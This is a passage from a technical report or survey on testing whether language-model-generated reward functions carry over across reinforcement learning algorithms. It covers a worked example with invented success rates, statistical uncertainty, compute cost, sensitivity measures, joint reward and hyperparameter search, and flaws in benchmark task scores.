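Some learners are noisier than others. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) compared PPO, SAC, TD-MPC2 and its predecessor TD-MPC, and found that TD-MPC varied least between identically configured runs. It is therefore safer to repeat the held-out learner too, and to divide by the square root of the product of the two self-correlations.

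Five rewards are too few for these comparisons. Kendall's correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.41 for five items, compared with 0.16 for 20. A team that wants to measure agreement could draw 20 candidates at random from the search and train one new PPO policy and two SAC policies under each. Together with the PPO scores from the search, these 60 trainings would give two sets of scores per learner.

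### A worked example

The following success rates are invented, and each is an average over five seeds. The first column is for the learner used in the search, and the next two are for learners the search never used.

| Reward | PPO, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | SAC | PPO, $\gamma$ = 0.95 | Mean of all three | Mean of held-out two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, winner | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.475 |
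| Generated, runner-up | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.547 | 0.460 |
| Generated, best of first round | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Reference reward | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| Task score only | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.083 | 0.115 |

All three learners can do the task, since each succeeds more than half the time under at least one reward. They rarely learn it from the task score alone, so they need more guidance.

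The winner beats the reference reward by 20 points under the search learner and loses by 9 on average under the other two. Whether it is overfitted therefore depends on which learners people will use it with. The winner is better by less than one point on average for a team that expects to use all three learners equally often, but the reference reward is better for someone who will only use the held-out two. If the held-out learners split their share of future runs equally, the two rewards break even when the search learner accounts for 31% of all runs.

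In this example, the search's revisions improved the reward for PPO and made it worse for SAC. Between the first round and the end of the search, the best score under PPO rose from 0.58 to 0.80, while the score under SAC fell from 0.57 to 0.45.

Five seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that runs with the same reward and learner have a standard deviation of 0.10. Ordinary 95% intervals for the winner's lead over the reference reward are then:

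| Learners | Winner minus reference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\gamma$ = 0.99 | +0.20 | +0.05 to +0.35 |
| Held-out two | −0.09 | −0.185 to +0.005 |
| All three | +0.007 | −0.07 to +0.08 |

The lead under the search learner is fairly secure. The loss under the held-out learners is likely but not quite established, and the result for all three is a tie. About 16 seeds would narrow the middle interval to 5 points either way. These intervals reflect only variation between seeds for these learners. Two other held-out learners might have given a different result, and running more seeds would not reduce that uncertainty.

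The rank correlation between PPO at 0.99 and each held-out learner is 0. Even this overstates the agreement, most of which comes from all the learners ranking the task score alone as worst. Among the other four rewards, the correlation is −0.67 for both held-out learners. With so few rewards, a report should give the full table of scores and treat the correlation as secondary.

The test report should also show the individual runs. Tanaka and Mahmood note that papers often report only the uncertainty of the average, which can understate how much runs differ, and they recommend percentiles instead. SAC's average of 0.45 could come from five runs near 0.45, or from three at 0.75 and two at zero. A team that can train five policies and keep the best would much prefer the second.

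### What the test costs

Training three learners on each of five rewards, with five seeds per pairing, takes 75 runs. One Eureka search at its published size trains up to 80 policies, so the test takes about as much training as the search. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 policies, and the test would add about 19% to that total.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that training a PPO policy on Meta-World took roughly nine minutes on eight processors. If the held-out learners were equally fast, 75 trainings would take about 11 hours. On HumanoidBench, where each policy took about 35 minutes, they would take 44 hours. Tuning by trying four settings for each of five rewards under two held-out learners would add 40 trainings.

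A smaller version of the test is still enough to answer the main question. Researchers often already retrain the winning reward with five new seeds. Adding the reference reward and two held-out learners, with five seeds for each combination, takes 25 more training runs, which is less than a third of the number in a search.

### Measuring the loss with one number

Adkins and colleagues developed a measure of how much an algorithm depends on tuning its hyperparameters for each environment. They take the average score with the best settings for each environment and subtract the average score with the single best compromise. The same formula works with learners in place of environments and rewards in place of settings:

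$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \max_{r} S(r,l) \;-\; \max_{r} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} S(r,l)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of learners and $S(r,l)$ is the average task score of learner $l$ trained under reward $r$. In the worked example, the best reward for each learner scores 0.80, 0.57 and 0.58, an average of 0.65. The best single reward, the winner, averages 0.583. So $\Phi$ is about 0.067, which is how much the average score would rise if each learner had its own best reward instead of the winner.

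This number describes a whole set of rewards and learners. To describe one reward, a tester can calculate its shortfall, the gap between its score with a given learner and the best score any reward achieved with that learner. The winner's shortfalls are 0 with the search learner, 0.12 with SAC and 0.08 with PPO at 0.95.

Noise inflates both measures, because the best of several noisy averages tends to be a lucky one. With five seeds, a $\Phi$ of 0.067 could easily be mostly luck. Adkins and colleagues used 200 runs per setting, and their study took about 4.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

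The original measure also rescales scores in each environment so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. This makes sense for robots whose returns differ by orders of magnitude, but success rates already share a scale, so it is better not to rescale them. If a strong learner succeeds 96% to 99% of the time under every reward, rescaling would stretch those three percentage points across the whole range and make a trivial disagreement look serious.

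Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting works. A tester could similarly make a reward look more general by adding near-copies of the search learner, or learners strong enough to succeed under any reasonable reward. Testers should therefore explain why they chose their learners.

Their other measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user must tune for each environment to keep 95% of the fully tuned performance. Applied to a reward, it would be the smallest number of coefficients that a user must change for each learner. A reward that needs one new weight is much easier to reuse than one that needs eight. But measuring this takes many training runs. Four coefficients with five values each give 625 versions of the reward, and testing every version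 on three learners with five seeds would take 9,375 runs. That is feasible in a gridworld but not for most robot tasks, where a tester might vary only the two or three largest terms.

### Using several learners during the search

Testing at the end can reveal a problem but can't fix it. Re-scoring the finalists takes the least compute of the ways to act earlier. After a normal search with PPO, the team trains the five best candidates under two more learners, with three seeds each, and picks the one with the best average. This adds 30 trainings to a search of 80. Because those two learners helped choose the reward, a fair final test needs another learner that played no part in the search or the choice. None of the systems described earlier chooses among finished generated rewards this way, although EvoNav moves its candidates from A2C to PPO during the search.

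A more thorough method trains every candidate under several learners. With three learners, 80 candidates need 240 trainings. The three-part model gives a rough idea of whether this is worthwhile. With the same invented variance shares, and scores that have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's expected lead under a new learner is:

| Search | Trainings | Lead with a new learner |
|---|---|---|
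| 80 candidates, one learner | 80 | 12 |
| 27 candidates, three learners | 81 | 12 |
| 240 candidates, one learner | 240 | 14 |
| 80 candidates, three learners | 240 | 15 |

With these shares, using the available training runs to test more candidates or more learners gives nearly the same result. When fit accounts for more of the variance, adding learners helps more. If general quality accounts for only 20% of the variance and fit for 60%, 27 candidates under three learners give a lead of about 5.8 points, compared with 4.8 for 80 candidates under one. This calculation leaves out feedback, which may be the stronger reason to use several learners. A language model given training curves from both PPO and SAC may be less likely to write a reward that suits only PPO.

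The team also has to decide how to combine the scores, and in the worked example different rules pick different rewards:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest score under the search learner | Generated winner (0.80) |
| Highest average over all three | Generated winner (0.583) |
| Highest worst score | Reference reward (0.55) |
| Smallest worst shortfall | Generated winner (0.12) |

The worst-score rule protects users of the least successful learner, but a learner that fails under every reward would make all candidates look equally bad. The shortfall rule avoids this by comparing each score with what that learner can achieve. An average is less sensitive to noise than either rule, because a single unlucky result can decide which reward those rules select. The average is probably the best default unless failure with one particular learner would be very serious.

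The closest published work with generated rewards concerns teams of agents. *LERO* (2025) trained three multi-agent algorithms, MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, with rewards written by a language model. On the Spread task, MAPPO improved by 33.3% with the generated reward. In one environment, however, the researchers suspected that parts of the reward conflicted with how VDN divides credit among agents. This suggests that the benefit of a generated reward can depend on the algorithm, but these comparisons don't show that any single finished reward works with all three.

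### Searching for the reward and the settings together

Booth and colleagues suggested optimizing the reward jointly with the rest of the learner. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tried this with hand-written reward terms. Their search could change three to seven term weights, depending on the task, along with four hyperparameters for PPO or seven for SAC.

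They first mapped how hyperparameters and reward weights interact in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. For pairs of one hyperparameter and one reward weight, they trained PPO at 100 values of each with ten seeds. The best weight for distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters. The best weight for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed at all. Some weights failed at every hyperparameter value tested. Parts of a reward can therefore depend heavily on the learner while others carry over, which is a reason to test coefficients separately where possible.

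For the full search they used DEHB, an optimizer that tries many configurations in short runs and gives the promising ones more training. It scored each configuration on three seeds. They repeated every search five times and retrained each winner with ten new seeds. The table gives median task scores for four of their experiments, where higher is better:

| What the search tuned | Ant, PPO | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SAC | Wiping a table, SAC |
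|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,785 | 4,196 | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights only | 6,706 | 4,464 | 5,284 | 108 |
| Hyperparameters only | 8,111 | 4,826 | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both | 8,049 | 5,433 | 6,033 | 136 |

Tuning both the reward and the hyperparameters worked best on the humanoid. On the other two tasks, the four-legged Ant and the wiping robot, tuning the hyperparameters alone did about as well as tuning both. Systems like Eureka correspond to the second row, since they change only the reward and not the learner. That gained little or nothing on those two tasks, while changing the hyperparameters helped considerably. A language model that repeatedly rewrites a reward may be compensating for a poor learning rate.

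The joint search did not need much more compute. Each search had a budget equal to 133 full-length trainings for PPO or 80 for SAC, whether it tuned one part or both. On the humanoid, this took about 36 hours with PPO and 60 with SAC. With SAC, the joint search usually matched the best single-part search after about a third of its budget.

But joint search finds a reward and hyperparameters that work well together, which doesn't make the reward more general. The reward may be even more closely fitted to its learner than one found at default settings. In their main experiments, Dierkes and colleagues did not train PPO with the reward weights found for SAC, or the reverse. Joint search suits a team that wants the best policy for its own use. Anyone who publishes the resulting reward should include the hyperparameters.

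None of the systems described earlier combines this approach with generated rewards. Some also search over other things, such as the robot's observations in LIMEN, but they do not tune the algorithm's settings. A language model could propose a discount factor and learning rate with each reward, and the search could score them together. Dierkes and colleagues used a predefined reward structure and left broader changes to the reward's form for future work.

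### Errors in the task score

Every version of this test uses the same task score for all learners. If that score is wrong, a reward can do well with every learner and still produce bad behavior.

Two members of the BIRD project team watched 257 video clips of policies trained in its searches, without knowing which search method had produced each clip. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behavior looked. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies scored above 75% on a scale based on the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, including some in which the robot flailed its way forward.

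FastTD3 trained all of those policies, but testing a second algorithm would not necessarily have exposed the problem. The scripted hopping and rocking policies described earlier earned similar scores, so the fault is in the scoring, not the learner. If PPO and SAC had also learned to flail under a generated reward, that would have counted as successful transfer in a cross-learner test. Most of the search methods on HumanoidBench also ranked candidates by the reference reward, so they selected for any behavior it wrongly rewards.

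The raters' judgments of task completion agreed most closely with the benchmark score on Meta-World, where the rank correlation was 0.78. It was 0.57 on MuJoCo, 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. A cross-learner test on Meta-World is therefore more trustworthy than one on HumanoidBench. Some of the disagreement arises because viewers can't easily judge speed or contact force from video. In one Assistax clip, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm even though it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

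The raters were authors of the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Still, most people would agree that a humanoid flailing its limbs isn't walking properly.

A tester can reduce this risk by watching a few policies from each combination of reward and learner, especially the high-scoring ones, and by logging quantities that video doesn't show, such as force. A vision-language model is not yet a good substitute for a person watching. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Watching the policies can also reveal differences between learners that the score doesn't reflect, such as the abrupt arm movements under FastTD3.
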